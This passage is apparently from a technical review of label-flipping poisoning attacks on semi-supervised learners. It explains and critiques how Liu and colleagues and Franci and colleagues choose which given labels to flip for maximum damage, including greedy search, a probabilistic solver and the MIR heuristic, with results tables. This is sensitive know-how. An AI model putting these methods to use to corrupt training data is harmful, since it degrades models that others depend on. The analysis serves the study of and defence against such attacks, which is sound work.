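Letting the method change the labels it is given can correct a wrong one. Suppose five inputs are all equally similar to one another, with four labelled +1 and one wrongly labelled −1. Label propagation would keep the wrong label. Label spreading with $\alpha$ at 0.99 gives that input a score of 0.59 in favour of +1, so the labels of its neighbours override its own. The drawback is that the same mechanism can override a correct label on an unusual input.

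The protection is weaker when labels are scarce, because most neighbours then have little information to pass on. If every input has the same total similarity to the others and $\alpha$ is 0.99, the neighbours can overrule a given label only if their average score for another class is above about 0.01. When each input's scores are added up across classes, the average total over all inputs equals the share of inputs that have labels. With 50 labels among 50,000 inputs, that average is 0.001, so a correction can happen only where correct labels are unusually close together. Zhou and colleagues show their method correcting mistakes, but in a toy example where a support vector machine had first labelled every point. The extra nodes that Zhu and colleagues suggest avoid this problem, because unlabelled inputs still take the full average of their neighbours' values.

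Attacks on real data offer some support for letting the algorithm revise the labels it is given, as label spreading does, instead of keeping them fixed, as label propagation does. When Franci and colleagues trained supervised models on the inferred labels of CIFAR-10 images, the error rate rose twice as steeply with label propagation as with label spreading. However, they chose which labels to flip using a measure modelled on label propagation, so some of the difference may be because the flips were less well suited to attacking label spreading.

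### How does a wrong label act in a neural network?

A graph neural network averages features, so it has no fixed matrix like $K$ that passes labels from node to node. A wrong label acts through training. Consider a simplified network that averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, giving a list of numbers $h_v$ for node $v$, and then multiplies this list by trained weights to get a score for each class. One training step on labelled node $i$ changes the score of node $v$ for class $c$ by

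$$\eta\,(h_v \cdot h_i)\,(y_{ic} - p_{ic}).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the network currently gives to class $c$ for node $i$, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 if node $i$ is labeled $c$ and 0 otherwise. The product $h_v \cdot h_i$ measures how similar the averaged features of nodes $v$ and $i$ are. If an attacker flips the label of node $i$, $y_{ic}$ is 1 for the wrong class, so training raises the score of that class for every node whose averaged features resemble those of node $i$.

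A wrong label can affect nodes with similar features anywhere in the graph, because all nodes share the same weights. For example, a wrong label on one paper can affect another on the same subject that uses the same words, even if no chain of citations connects them. The damage is greater nearby because neighbourhood averaging gives linked nodes many of the same features, so training on one strongly affects the other. In a graph with homophily, most of the affected neighbours belong to the mislabelled node's true class.

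Without the links, a wrong label could affect other predictions only through the shared weights. Gosch and colleagues found that when they divided a graph's links among more than 50 parts, each part had almost no links left, and the networks performed no better than ones that ignore links.

The formula describes a single step of a simplified network. Real networks have several layers, and the features they compute change during training. They also fit all the given labels together, so correct labels on similar nodes counteract the wrong label's effect on the weights. A flexible network may fit the wrong label as an exception and hardly change its other predictions.

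In a network that trains on pseudo-labels, one wrong label can lead to others that reinforce it. Suppose an attacker labels one cat photograph "dog". If the network becomes confident that a few similar, unlabelled photographs also show dogs, it trains on them as dogs, which may make it confident about others. After several rounds, dozens of wrong pseudo-labels could reinforce the original one. In label propagation, by contrast, the labels' influences on an input always add up to 1, and repeating the calculation doesn't increase them.

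The rule for accepting pseudo-labels affects whether the error grows. Gosch and colleagues' self-training method adds a fixed number of the most confident predictions for each class, so a class whose only given label is wrong would still receive its full number of new labels. FixMatch instead requires a confidence of at least 0.95, so the correct labels of other cats might keep the network from ever accepting "dog" for the similar photographs.

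### Are semi-supervised learners more exposed than supervised ones?

Franci and colleagues write that semi-supervised learning is vulnerable to poisoning because it relies more heavily on data quality than supervised learning does. The claim is plausible, but it combines the effect of having few labels with the effect of spreading them to unlabeled data.

Having few labels makes any learner fragile. The influences on each unlabelled input add up to 1, so with 50 given labels and 49,950 unlabelled inputs, each label has a total influence of 999 on average. A supervised learner could instead give each input the label of the nearest labelled example. With the same labels and inputs, each label would also decide 999 predictions on average. If there are two classes with one label each, a single flip leaves both kinds of learner with examples of only one class, and both will get every input of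 the other class wrong.

Spreading the labels doesn't change this average, but it can make the labels' influence more equal or less equal. Label propagation can give one label control of a whole cluster, including inputs far from it, which is why a is so damaging in the worked example. It can also let several labels affect a prediction that a nearest-neighbour learner would base on just one.

One more correct label makes the example less fragile. Suppose a new input d, labelled +1, is linked to u2 with weight 2. Flipping a now changes the predictions for u1, u2 and u3 to −0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so only u1 has the wrong sign. The attacker can instead flip d, which reverses u2 and u3, so the worst single flip now reverses two predictions rather than three.

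Liu and colleagues make the same argument to explain their experiments, in which label propagation tended to resist attacks better with more labels on all four data sets. They say the learner can recover the lost information from other labelled inputs. But the attacker can choose a place where few other labels have much influence, so correct labels elsewhere may not help.

Adding labels also helps less if the attacker can flip a fixed percentage of them. In Franci and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, flipping 5 per cent of the labels raised the error to about 17 per cent with either 650 or 3,250 labels. The attacker needed five times as many flips with the larger set, so each flip caused about 10 extra mistakes, compared with about 57 in the smaller set.

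To test whether spreading itself increases the risk, researchers would need to give a supervised and a semi-supervised learner the same few labels, then use the best attack against each with the same budget. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Franci and colleagues ran this comparison. Franci and colleagues did train supervised models, but always on the inferred labels as well as the poisoned given ones.

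Results from separate studies can't replace a direct comparison. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped up to 20 per cent of 8,000 labels and found that accuracy fell by at most about 7 percentage points. The attacks on label propagation seem more damaging, but Khan and Abusager chose their flips at random and their classifiers had far more labels.

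A fair test would also have to report both the final error and how much the attack increased it. Zhou and colleagues compared learners on clean handwritten digits with between 4 and 50 labels, and label spreading made clearly fewer mistakes than the two supervised methods they tried. Starting from a lower error, a semi-supervised learner could lose more accuracy to an attack than a supervised one and still make fewer mistakes.

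The closest to a controlled comparison comes from Gosch and colleagues, and it favours spreading labels to unlabelled data. They divided the labels of Cora-ML among 80 graph neural networks, about ten each, and had the networks vote on every prediction. Without pseudo-labels, the vote was only about 40 per cent accurate. When each network first added pseudo-labels derived from its own few labels, accuracy rose to around 80 per cent, and more of the correct predictions were provably safe from a given number of flipped labels. However, each flipped label could affect only one network, and the other 79 could outvote it, a protection that a single semi-supervised learner lacks.

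## How can an attacker search for the most damaging labels to flip?

An attacker with the influence matrix $K$ can calculate how any set of flips affects label propagation without retraining the learner. Finding the most damaging set is the hard part. Xuanqing Liu, Si Si, Xiaojin Zhu, Yang Li and Cho-Jui Hsieh developed methods for two tasks: classification, where each label is a class, and regression, where each label is a number such as a price. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted their paper in 2019 as the start of a new line of research, but asked for a clearer explanation of why anyone would poison such a learner.

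Regression is easier to attack than classification because the attacker can change a numeric label by any amount. The attacker can use small changes to find which direction does more damage. This doesn't work for class labels, which can only be flipped or left as they are.

### Attacking labels that are numbers

In regression, the attacker adds a change $\delta_j$ to each given label $y_j$. The budget limits the overall size of the changes instead of their number:

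$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2} \le d$$

With $d = 3$, for example, the attacker could change one label by 3 or nine labels by 1 each.

The predictions are $K y_l$ before the attack and $K(y_l + \delta)$ after it, so the attack moves them by $K\delta$. An attacker who doesn't know the true values of the unlabelled inputs can treat the clean predictions as correct and try to move them as far as possible:

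$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert K\delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le d$$

This problem has an exact solution. Multiplying by $K$ stretches a list of changes the most in the direction of $K$'s top right singular vector, $v_1$. The best attack is therefore $d\,v_1$ or $-d\,v_1$, which standard software can compute.

In the earlier example with labels a, b and c, $v_1$ is about (0.94, 0.33, 0.05). Most of the change goes to a, the label with an easy route to three of the four unlabelled inputs. A change of size 1 in this direction moves the predictions by 1.38, measured in the same way. A change of the same size would move them by 1.31 if it went only to a, and by 1.15 if it were split equally among all three labels.

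If the attacker knows the true values $y_u$, the best attack also depends on the errors that the learner already makes, $r = K y_l - y_u$. The attacker now maximises $\lVert K\delta + r \rVert_2^2$. The two directions $v_1$ and $-v_1$ are no longer equally good, because one tends to add to the existing errors and the other tends to cancel them. Liu and colleagues rewrite the problem as

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le d}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + g^\top \delta, \qquad H = -K^\top K, \quad g = -K^\top r.$$

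This is a nonconvex trust region problem. "Trust region" means the solution has to lie inside a ball, here of radius $d$. "Nonconvex" means a method that always moves downhill may stop at a low point that isn't the lowest.

The solver of Liu and colleagues avoids this by starting near the centre of the ball with a small step in the direction $-g$, in which the existing errors grow fastest. It then moves downhill to the surface of the ball and continues downhill along it. They prove that this route leads to the best possible attack unless $g$ is exactly perpendicular to $v_1$, which they say hardly ever happens in practice. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that methods already existed for similar problems and asked what made this one harder to analyse.

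The attack usually changes nearly every label a little, which may be impractical for someone with access to only a few. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a version that also limits how many labels change. On two regression data sets, with 1,000 and 300 labels, the error rose quickly as the attacker was allowed to change the first few labels, then levelled off near the error from the attack without this limit.

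### Why the attacker can't try every set of flips

For two classes, let $s_j$ be −1 if the attacker flips label $j$ and +1 otherwise. The attacker wants to maximise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j K_{ij}\, s_j\, y_j\Big) - y_i\Big)^2$$

with at most $k$ flips, where $y_i$ is the true class of unlabelled input $i$. Each wrong prediction adds 2 to the total and each correct one adds nothing, so the formula simply counts mistakes.

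An attacker who flips three of 50 labels has 19,600 possible sets to choose from, and a computer could test them all quickly. Flipping 30 of 1,000 labels allows about $2.4 \times 10^{57}$ sets, which is too many to test.

The methods that work for regression don't help here, because the sign function hides small improvements. A vote that falls from 0.9 to 0.1 still gives the correct class, so the number of mistakes stays the same even though the prediction is now much easier to reverse.

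### Greedy search

The simplest alternative is greedy search, which chooses one flip at a time. It starts with the clean labels, tries flipping each one in turn, and keeps the flip that adds the most mistakes. It then repeats this with the remaining labels, keeping the flips already chosen, until it has used up the budget. With 1,000 labels and 30 flips, it tests just under 30,000 candidates. Each test takes little computation, since the computer only has to adjust the current votes by the influence of one label and count the wrong signs.

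Greedy search goes wrong when flips do little harm separately but a lot together. Suppose ten unlabelled inputs each depend equally on three labels, p, q and r. Two other unlabelled inputs depend on one label each, one on m and the other on n. All the labels and predictions are initially correct, and the attacker can flip two labels.

| Labels flipped | Mistakes among the ten inputs | Mistakes among the other two | Total |
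|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| m and n | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| p and m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p and q | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Flipping p lowers the votes of the ten inputs from 1 to 0.33, which causes no mistakes. Greedy search therefore flips m and then n, each of which causes one mistake. It ends with two mistakes, although flipping p and q would have caused ten.

In this small example, greedy search would catch up if it had four flips, because only p, q and r are left after m and n. In a larger data set, many labels might each control one or two inputs, and greedy search could use its whole budget on them.

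In earlier work on support vector machines, Xiao and colleagues tried two ways to deal with flips that depend on each other. They built up sets of flips whose effects on the error were correlated, as those of p, q and r are. They also let labels take values between the two classes, so that they could follow the gradient of the error. Liu and colleagues' approach is closer to the second, but they didn't compare it with either.

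### The probabilistic solver

Instead of deciding on flips one by one, the probabilistic solver gives each label $j$ a probability $\alpha_j$ of being flipped. It adjusts all the probabilities together to increase the expected damage:

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \Big(\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j K_{ij}\, z_j\, y_j\Big) - y_i\Big)^2\right] - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

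Here $z_j$ is −1 with probability $\alpha_j$ and +1 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these random flips. The last term keeps the flip probabilities low, and the attacker chooses its strength $\lambda$ to suit the budget.

Random flips help because the solver evaluates each label in combination with others. In the example above, suppose each label flips with probability one half. Flipping p then decides the class of the ten inputs whenever exactly one of q and r has also flipped, which happens half the time. On average, flipping p adds five mistakes, while flipping m adds one. When the probabilities are below about 5 per cent, q and r flip so rarely that flipping p adds fewer mistakes on average than flipping m. The solver can therefore miss the best combination if it starts with low probabilities or if the penalty lowers them too soon.

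Liu and colleagues need a smooth calculation to adjust the probabilities by gradient methods, so they first replace the sign function with $\tanh$, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from −1 to 1. Moving a vote closer to zero then counts as partial progress.

This change alone would fix greedy search in the example. With $\tanh$, flipping p scores higher than flipping m at the first step, because it weakens ten predictions at once, so greedy search would flip p and then q. If the group had seven inputs instead of ten, greedy search would again choose m and n. Liu and colleagues tested greedy search only with the sign function, so their results don't separate the benefit of smoothing from the benefit of random flips.

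The random flips also need smoothing, because a value that jumps between −1 and +1 has no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues replace each one with

$$z_j = \frac{2}{1 + \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\log\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} + G_j\right)\right)} - 1.$$

The random number $G_j$ is the difference between two draws from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many values. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $z_j$ tends to be to −1 or +1. As $\tau$ approaches zero, $z_j$ approaches −1 with probability $\alpha_j$ and +1 otherwise. At higher temperatures, $z_j$ can also take values in between.

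The solver draws the random numbers $G_j$, calculates how the damage would change if each $\alpha_j$ were slightly higher, and averages the results over several draws. It then adjusts the probabilities and repeats. When it has finished, the attacker flips the $k$ labels with the highest probabilities.

That last step can separate flips that only work together. Suppose there were two groups of ten inputs, and each group had its own three labels. All six labels might end up with nearly the same probability, and the top two could come from different groups, so flipping them would cause no mistakes. The solver is not guaranteed to find the best flips, or even to do better than greedy search. A reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper criticised this part for its lack of theory.

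### How much damage did the attacks do?

Liu and colleagues tested their attacks on two regression and two classification data sets. In each one they chose the labelled inputs at random and treated the rest as unlabelled.

| Data set | What the learner predicts | Inputs | Features per input | Labelled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cadata | House prices in California | 8,000 | 8 | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 |
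| E2006 | How much a company's share price will vary, from its annual report | 19,227 | 150,360 | 100, 300 or 700 |
| mnist17 | Whether a handwritten digit is a 1 or a 7 | 26,014 | 780 | 50, 100 or 200 |
| rcv1 | Which of two groups of topics a news story belongs to | 20,242 | 47,236 | 500, 1,000 or 3,000 |

In the main experiments, the attacker knew the true labels and the learner's kernel width, $\gamma$. The classification experiments used greedy search, the simpler of the two methods, which produced the paper's best-known result. On mnist17, flipping three labels reduced accuracy from 98.46 to 50 per cent.

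Liu and colleagues give three different figures for the number of flips needed on mnist17: two in the abstract, both in the paper and on the conference's own page, three in the main experiment, and five in a later comparison. Three is the safest figure to quote, because the paper describes that experiment and gives an exact starting accuracy. With 50 labels, testing all 1,225 pairs would show whether two flips are enough for a given choice of labelled images.

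The size of the data set is also unclear. The abstract mentions 50,000 training images, but the table of data sets lists 26,014, exactly twice the number of ones and sevens in the standard MNIST training set (13,007). Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Based on the figure of 26,014, three flips reversed about 12,600 predictions, or 4,200 each. With 50 labels, the average label's total influence is only about 520. The three labels may have had much more influence than the rest, like label a in the worked example. Or many votes may already have been close to zero, so that a small shift pushed them all to the same side. A learner that calls every image a one would get about half of them wrong. Zhu and colleagues had found that a threshold of zero worked badly on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues used that threshold and did not test the adjustment for class sizes, which might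 have prevented much of the damage if near-ties caused most of it.

On rcv1, the attacker needed to flip about 30 of 1,000 labels to bring the error to around 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this data set much harder to poison. It did take more flips, but 30 of 1,000 labels is a smaller share (3 per cent) than three of 50 (6 per cent).

They also used rcv1 to compare their two classification methods, with budgets from 0 to 29 flips. At larger budgets the probabilistic solver caused more mistakes than greedy search, which got stuck with flips that it couldn't improve by changing one at a time. They write in the abstract that the solver works "much better", but the scale on their chart of the difference runs only from −2 to 6 percentage points. The harm done by either method was far greater than the difference between them. The solver's advantage could be larger on data where more predictions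 depend on several labels at once, as in the example with p, q and r.

For regression, Liu and colleagues measured the root mean squared error, a typical distance between the predicted and true values that gives extra weight to large mistakes. On cadata, with house prices scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an attack of size 3 raised this error from 0.2 to 0.3. They describe the attack as very small because the list of given labels has a size of 37.36. Labels between 0 and 1 can reach that size only if there are at least 1,396 of them, which fits the tests with 2,000 labels but not those with 500 or 1,000. The same attack would be larger relative to the labels in those smaller sets.

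### Does the search beat simpler attacks?

Liu and colleagues compared their attacks with three baselines. The first changed labels at random. The second flipped the labels of the inputs with the highest degree, which is an input's total similarity to all other inputs. The third used PageRank, a score that is high for inputs strongly linked to other high-scoring inputs. For regression, the degree and PageRank attacks changed every label in proportion to its input's score and used the gradient of the error to decide whether to raise or lower the label.

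None of the baselines reduced accuracy much on mnist17 or rcv1 with budgets of a few flips, and the regression baselines were also weaker than the optimised attack. Because the attacker flipped the same number of labels each time, this shows that the choice of labels matters.

On an undirected graph, such as a similarity graph, the basic form of PageRank is proportional to degree. The usual version adds random jumps, which change the scores somewhat. Degree and PageRank both ignore where the other labelled inputs are, so an attacker using either one can pick an input in a crowded region, where several other labels would outweigh a wrong one. A stronger baseline would have ranked the labels by their influence on the unlabelled inputs, which the attacker can read directly from $K$.

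More labels made the learner harder to attack, but Liu and colleagues used the same range of flips for each label set. Three flips change 6 per cent of 50 labels but only 1.5 per cent of 200, so part of the improvement comes from the attacker changing a smaller share of the labels.

### What if the attacker knows less?

In the tests on mnist17 and rcv1, an attacker who used the clean predictions in place of the true labels chose the same flips, except on rcv1 with a budget of one. On the two regression data sets, this substitution made the attack only slightly weaker.

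This is probably because the clean predictions were already good. On mnist17, they were wrong for only 1.54 per cent of the images, so changing a prediction nearly always added a mistake. If the learner did badly on clean data, an attacker without the true labels would sometimes count a corrected mistake as a success. Hiding the true labels is therefore a poor defence for a learner that works well.

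The attacker may also have the wrong kernel width. Liu and colleagues tested this on cadata with 1,000 labels and a learner that used $\gamma = 1$. When the attacker used $\gamma = 1/8$, the error after the attack was 0.218 instead of 0.223. If the clean error was about 0.2, as in the main experiment, the wrong width reduced the damage by roughly a fifth.

Guessing $\gamma$ too high was worse, because the inputs are then nearly isolated in the attacker's version of the graph, and a changed label seems to affect few others. Liu and colleagues recommend guessing low, but they tested wrong values only for regression. A small error in $K$ might matter more when the attacker has to choose a few labels to flip completely. An attacker who has all the inputs and given labels could also choose $\gamma$ by validation, as the learner does, and might arrive at nearly the same value.

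### How far do these results apply?

The classification attack handles only two classes, so the attacker never has to decide which wrong class to assign. The experiments used data sets that were already old in 2019 and only classical learners, whose predictions the attacker could write as a matrix multiplied by the given labels. Liu and colleagues left deep semi-supervised learning for future work.

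The one inductive method tested was manifold regularisation, which trains a model to fit the given labels while giving similar predictions for similar inputs, whether labelled or not. When the model is linear, its predictions are again a fixed matrix multiplied by the given labels, so the regression attack works unchanged. In a test on cadata, the learner trained on 500 labelled and 3,500 unlabelled inputs and then made predictions for 4,000 new ones. For this learner, the attack harmed predictions for the new inputs, which the attacker couldn't see, about as much as predictions for the unlabelled training inputs.

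The calculations also grow quickly with the amount of data. The table of similarities has roughly 675 million entries for about 26,000 unlabelled inputs, and would have a trillion for a million inputs. One reviewer doubted that the approach could handle large data sets, although the learner needs the same table unless it keeps only the strongest links. Other criticisms in the conference's reviews were that the paper proposed no countermeasures and included little about earlier research on the stability of these learners, which might have helped explain why some data sets were so fragile.

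Few researchers seem to have kept looking for better flips against label propagation itself. The later attacks on graph data that Bissessur and colleagues list all target graph neural networks. Liu, Huang and Yi, for instance, attack label propagation only to find flips that will harm a neural network. Researchers have also continued to develop search methods for supervised learning. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes a greedy attack on logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, that finds the most harmful flips at each step of training. Choosing the best flips at each step may not produce the best attack overall, for the same reason that greedy search flips m and n.

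## Can the most influential labels be found without a search?

An attacker can often skip the search and rank the given labels by how many unlabelled inputs each seems to influence. In 2020, Adriano Franci, Maxime Cordy, Martin Gubri, Mike Papadakis and Yves Le Traon, of the University of Luxembourg, posted an attack that does this, and they published it in 2022. It scores every label using the similarity graph and flips the labels with the highest scores. The scores predicted the damage from single flips almost perfectly on handwritten digits, but much less accurately on photographs.

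### Direct influence and the major influence range

The influence $K_{ij}$ is the chance that a random walk from unlabelled input $i$ ends at label $j$, by any route. Franci and colleagues replace it with direct influence, the chance that the walk goes from $i$ to $j$ in a single step:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{D_{ii}}$$

Label $j$ is a major influencer of input $i$ if it holds more than half of the direct influence that all the given labels have on $i$. The major influence range (MIR) of a label is the number of unlabelled inputs for which it is the major influencer:

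$$\mathrm{MIR}(j) = \#\left\{\, i \in u \;:\; \frac{e_{ij}}{\sum_{k \in l} e_{ik}} > \tfrac{1}{2} \right\}$$

An attacker with a budget of $k$ flips the $k$ labels with the highest MIR.

The threshold of one half makes a search unnecessary. A label that really has more than half the influence on an input decides its class, so no other flip can undo the effect of flipping it. Two labels can't both have more than half, so each input counts towards at most one label's score, and the attacker can add up the scores without counting any input twice.

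The attacker also doesn't need to know or estimate the true classes of the unlabelled inputs. MIR counts the predictions expected to change without checking whether they were correct, but this matters little if the learner does well on clean data.

The total similarity $D_{ii}$ cancels out of the ratio, which leaves only the similarities between input $i$ and the labelled inputs. Links between unlabelled inputs therefore have no effect on the score. MIR treats label propagation as a much simpler supervised classifier, which predicts each input's label directly from the labelled examples and gives more weight to similar ones.

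(The formula that Franci and colleagues print also divides each similarity by the label's own total similarity, which gives less weight to labels in crowded regions. They present this as equivalent to the usual solution for label propagation, but in general the two agree only if every input has the same total similarity.)

### Where the shortcut goes wrong

The earlier example with labels a, b and c and unlabelled inputs u1 to u4 shows what direct influence misses.

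| Label | Inputs for which it is the major influencer | MIR | Mistakes after flipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | u1 | 1 | 3 |
| b | u3 | 1 | 0 |
| c | u4 | 1 | 1 |

All three labels have the same score, so an attacker with one flip would have to guess. The input u2 isn't linked to any label, so it counts toward none of their scores, although a has three quarters of the total influence on it. The only label linked to u3 is b, so u3 counts toward b's score. But a walk from u3 goes straight to b only one time in six. Otherwise it goes to u2, and from there it usually ends at a.

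These errors are less likely in a dense similarity graph, where every input has at least a weak link to every label. If there are many labels, the ones most similar to an input are also likely to be the ones that longer routes reach. The shortcut can still fail in a long, thin cluster with a single label at one end, which is the situation where semi-supervised learning is most useful. Inputs at the far end get their class through a chain of similar inputs, and their most similar labelled example may belong to the other class.

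Franci and colleagues labelled at least 5 per cent of the inputs, the smallest share that gave acceptable accuracy on all their data sets. In the experiment where Liu and colleagues needed to flip only three labels, about 0.2 per cent of the inputs had labels. Routes to a label are longer when labels are that scarce, so the good results for MIR may not hold there.

MIR can also fail when all the influence is direct. In the earlier example, none of the labels p, q and r has more than half of the influence on any input, so each has an MIR of 0, while m and n each have an MIR of 1. An attacker who used MIR to choose two labels to flip would pick m and n, as greedy search does, and miss the far more damaging pair p and q.

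How often this happens depends on the kernel's width parameter, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is low enough, every label could score zero. Franci and colleagues report using the default settings of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library whose documentation gives a default $\gamma$ of 20 for *LabelSpreading*. At that value, a label at a distance of 1 has about 67 times the direct influence of a label at a distance of 1.1, so nearly every input would have a major influencer.

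### How well does MIR predict the damage?

Franci and colleagues tested the scores on three tasks: telling handwritten 1s from 7s (13,007 MNIST images), cats from ships (10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs), and one group of news stories from another (20,242 stories from rcv1). They labelled 5, 15 or 25 per cent of the inputs at random. They then flipped one label at a time, ran the learner again, and compared the resulting error with the label's MIR.

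The table gives the range of Kendall's rank correlation over the three shares of labels. The correlation is 1 if MIR ranks the labels in exactly the right order of damage and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance.

| Data set | Label propagation | Label spreading |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.59 to 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, cat against ship | 0.41 to 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.35 |
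| rcv1 | 0.47 to 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.43 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.96 means that MIR orders 98 per cent of all pairs of labels correctly. A correlation of 0.30 means that it orders 65 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Franci and colleagues attribute the weaker results on CIFAR-10 to the greater distance between its two classes. Another likely reason is that label propagation got 17 to 19 per cent of the photographs wrong on clean data, compared with about 1 per cent of the digits. MIR does not account for flips that correct existing mistakes. If a flip reverses ten predictions, two of which were already wrong, the number of mistakes rises by six rather than ten.

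They also conclude that a label with twice the MIR does twice the damage. This is reasonable for the digits, where the linear correlation under label propagation was 0.97 or higher. For the photographs, the correlation was about 0.5, so MIR explained only about a quarter of the variation in damage.

### Does the damage reach a second model?

Franci and colleagues used two supervised models in their inductive tests: a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on each input, and a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Both learn very differently from label propagation.

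They report that, with a quarter of the inputs labelled, flipping a fifth of those labels raised the error by between 16 per cent (digits, label spreading, random forest) and 45 per cent (photographs, label propagation, perceptron). The higher figure doesn't match their results table, in which the perceptron's error rises from 16.5 to 40.5 per cent, an increase of 24 percentage points.

Smaller attacks did much less harm to the second model. With 3,250 labelled digits and 5 per cent of the labels flipped, the random forest misclassified only 1.6 per cent of new digits and the perceptron 4.6 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for label propagation itself. Both models evidently tolerate many wrong labels as long as the correct labels around them are in a clear majority. When the attacker flipped 20 per cent, almost half of the inferred labels were wrong, and the error rose to 34 per cent for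 the random forest and 22 per cent for the perceptron.

### Is MIR better than a search?

Franci and colleagues compared MIR with the greedy search and the probabilistic solver of Liu and colleagues, using their published code. The table shows percentage error rates when a quarter of the inputs were labelled and a fifth of those labels were flipped. Label propagation inferred the missing labels in every case.

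| Data set | Model tested | Clean | MIR | Greedy search | Probabilistic solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Label propagation | 0.6 | 48.9 | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 0.4 | 33.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | Perceptron | 0.9 | 22.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label propagation | 17.3 | 44.2 | 29.0 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random forest | 15.5 | 39.9 | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Perceptron | 16.5 | 40.5 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
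| rcv1 | Label propagation | 6.9 | 49.7 | 39.6 | 40.1 |
| rcv1 | Random forest | 5.7 | 32.6 | 30.1 | 53.4 |
| rcv1 | Perceptron | 6.7 | 40.8 | 40.1 | 42.6 |

MIR did more damage to label propagation than either search method did, on every data set and at every budget. Franci and colleagues report that MIR's average increase in error over all the tests was 50 per cent larger than that of the earlier attacks.

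The results for the digits look suspicious, though. With 650 labels, greedy search produced an error of 3.04 per cent whether the attacker flipped 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent of them. Liu and colleagues had produced an error of about 50 per cent by flipping three labels of 50. Greedy search also starts by measuring how many mistakes each single flip causes, which is what MIR estimates. The two measures agreed almost perfectly on the digits, so greedy search should have found nearly the same labels as MIR.

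The probabilistic solver may have done no better than flipping labels at random. If each unlabelled digit took its class from a single label, randomly flipping 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the labels would give errors of about 6, 11, 16 and 21 per cent. With 650 labels, the solver's errors were 5.4, 9.7, 15.1 and 19.5 per cent. Franci and colleagues don't report a test with random flips, which would have shown whether the solver did better. They also don't say whether the search code and the learner used the same kernel width. If the widths differed, the search chose the best flips for a different graph from the one the learner used.

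On the photographs, greedy search sometimes did better than MIR at small budgets. With 1,500 labels and 5 per cent of them flipped, it raised the perceptron's error to 31.2 per cent, compared with 19.05 per cent for MIR.

The comparison on rcv1 is more informative because both search methods did more damage there as the budget grew. Franci and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MIR and the probabilistic solver over all the rcv1 results, but those results differed by type of model. MIR won all 12 comparisons on label propagation, mostly by a few percentage points, while the solver won 21 of the 24 on the supervised models, sometimes by more than 20 points.

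In one of those comparisons, with a quarter of the inputs labelled and 10 per cent of the labels flipped, MIR caused more wrong inferred labels than the solver (33 against 28 per cent). But the random forest's error was 14 per cent after the MIR attack and 34 per cent after the solver's. The kind of mistake evidently matters as well as the number. If the solver's flips mostly caused one class to be mislabelled as another, the trees could have learned those mistakes as a general rule, while scattered mistakes would tend to cancel out when the trees voted. Franci and colleagues did not investigate this.

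### How much faster is it?

Franci and colleagues timed how long each method took to choose 20 labels on a machine with 12 virtual processors. These are the median times in seconds:

| Data set | MIR | Probabilistic solver | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.67 | 29.65 | 86.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.44 | 17.52 | 479.02 |
| rcv1 | 55.45 | 109.51 | 711.25 |

MIR was therefore 2 to 4 times faster than the probabilistic solver and 11 to 74 times faster than greedy search. The speedup is "2 to 3 times" in one place in the paper's introduction and "2 to 74 times" in another, both roughly consistent with these measurements. None of the measured times support the abstract's claim of "multiple orders of magnitude". Greedy search does take longer in proportion to the number of flips, so by extrapolation it might take about 1,900 times as long as MIR to choose 500 labels on CIFAR-10. This doesn't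 apply to the probabilistic solver, whose running time hardly depends on the number of flips.

The difference would rarely matter to an attacker who acts only once, since even the slowest run took only about 12 minutes. It would matter more on larger data sets, because the time for MIR grows with the square of the number of inputs, while the time to compute $K$ by standard methods grows with the cube.

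At the sizes in these tests, an attacker could have computed $K$. A table of similarities for 20,242 inputs takes up about 3.3 gigabytes, and the machine had 45 gigabytes of memory. Franci and colleagues did not also rank the labels by total influence, which would have shown how much accuracy the shortcut loses.

### Why did label spreading soften the attack?

Under label spreading, MIR was a poorer guide to the damage than under label propagation, and the error of the supervised models rose less steeply as the attacker flipped more labels. Label spreading can let neighbours override a flipped label, but that is unlikely to explain these differences, because it was practically impossible at the $\alpha$ of 0.1 that Franci and colleagues report. (The default in scikit-learn's current documentation is 0.2, and Zhou and colleagues used 0.99.) With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a labelled input takes nine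 tenths of its score from its given label. If all inputs have the same total similarity, the neighbours can never outweigh that label.

A better explanation is that label spreading scales down the links of inputs in crowded regions, so a label in a sparse region has more influence than it would under label propagation. The most influential labels may therefore differ between the two learners.

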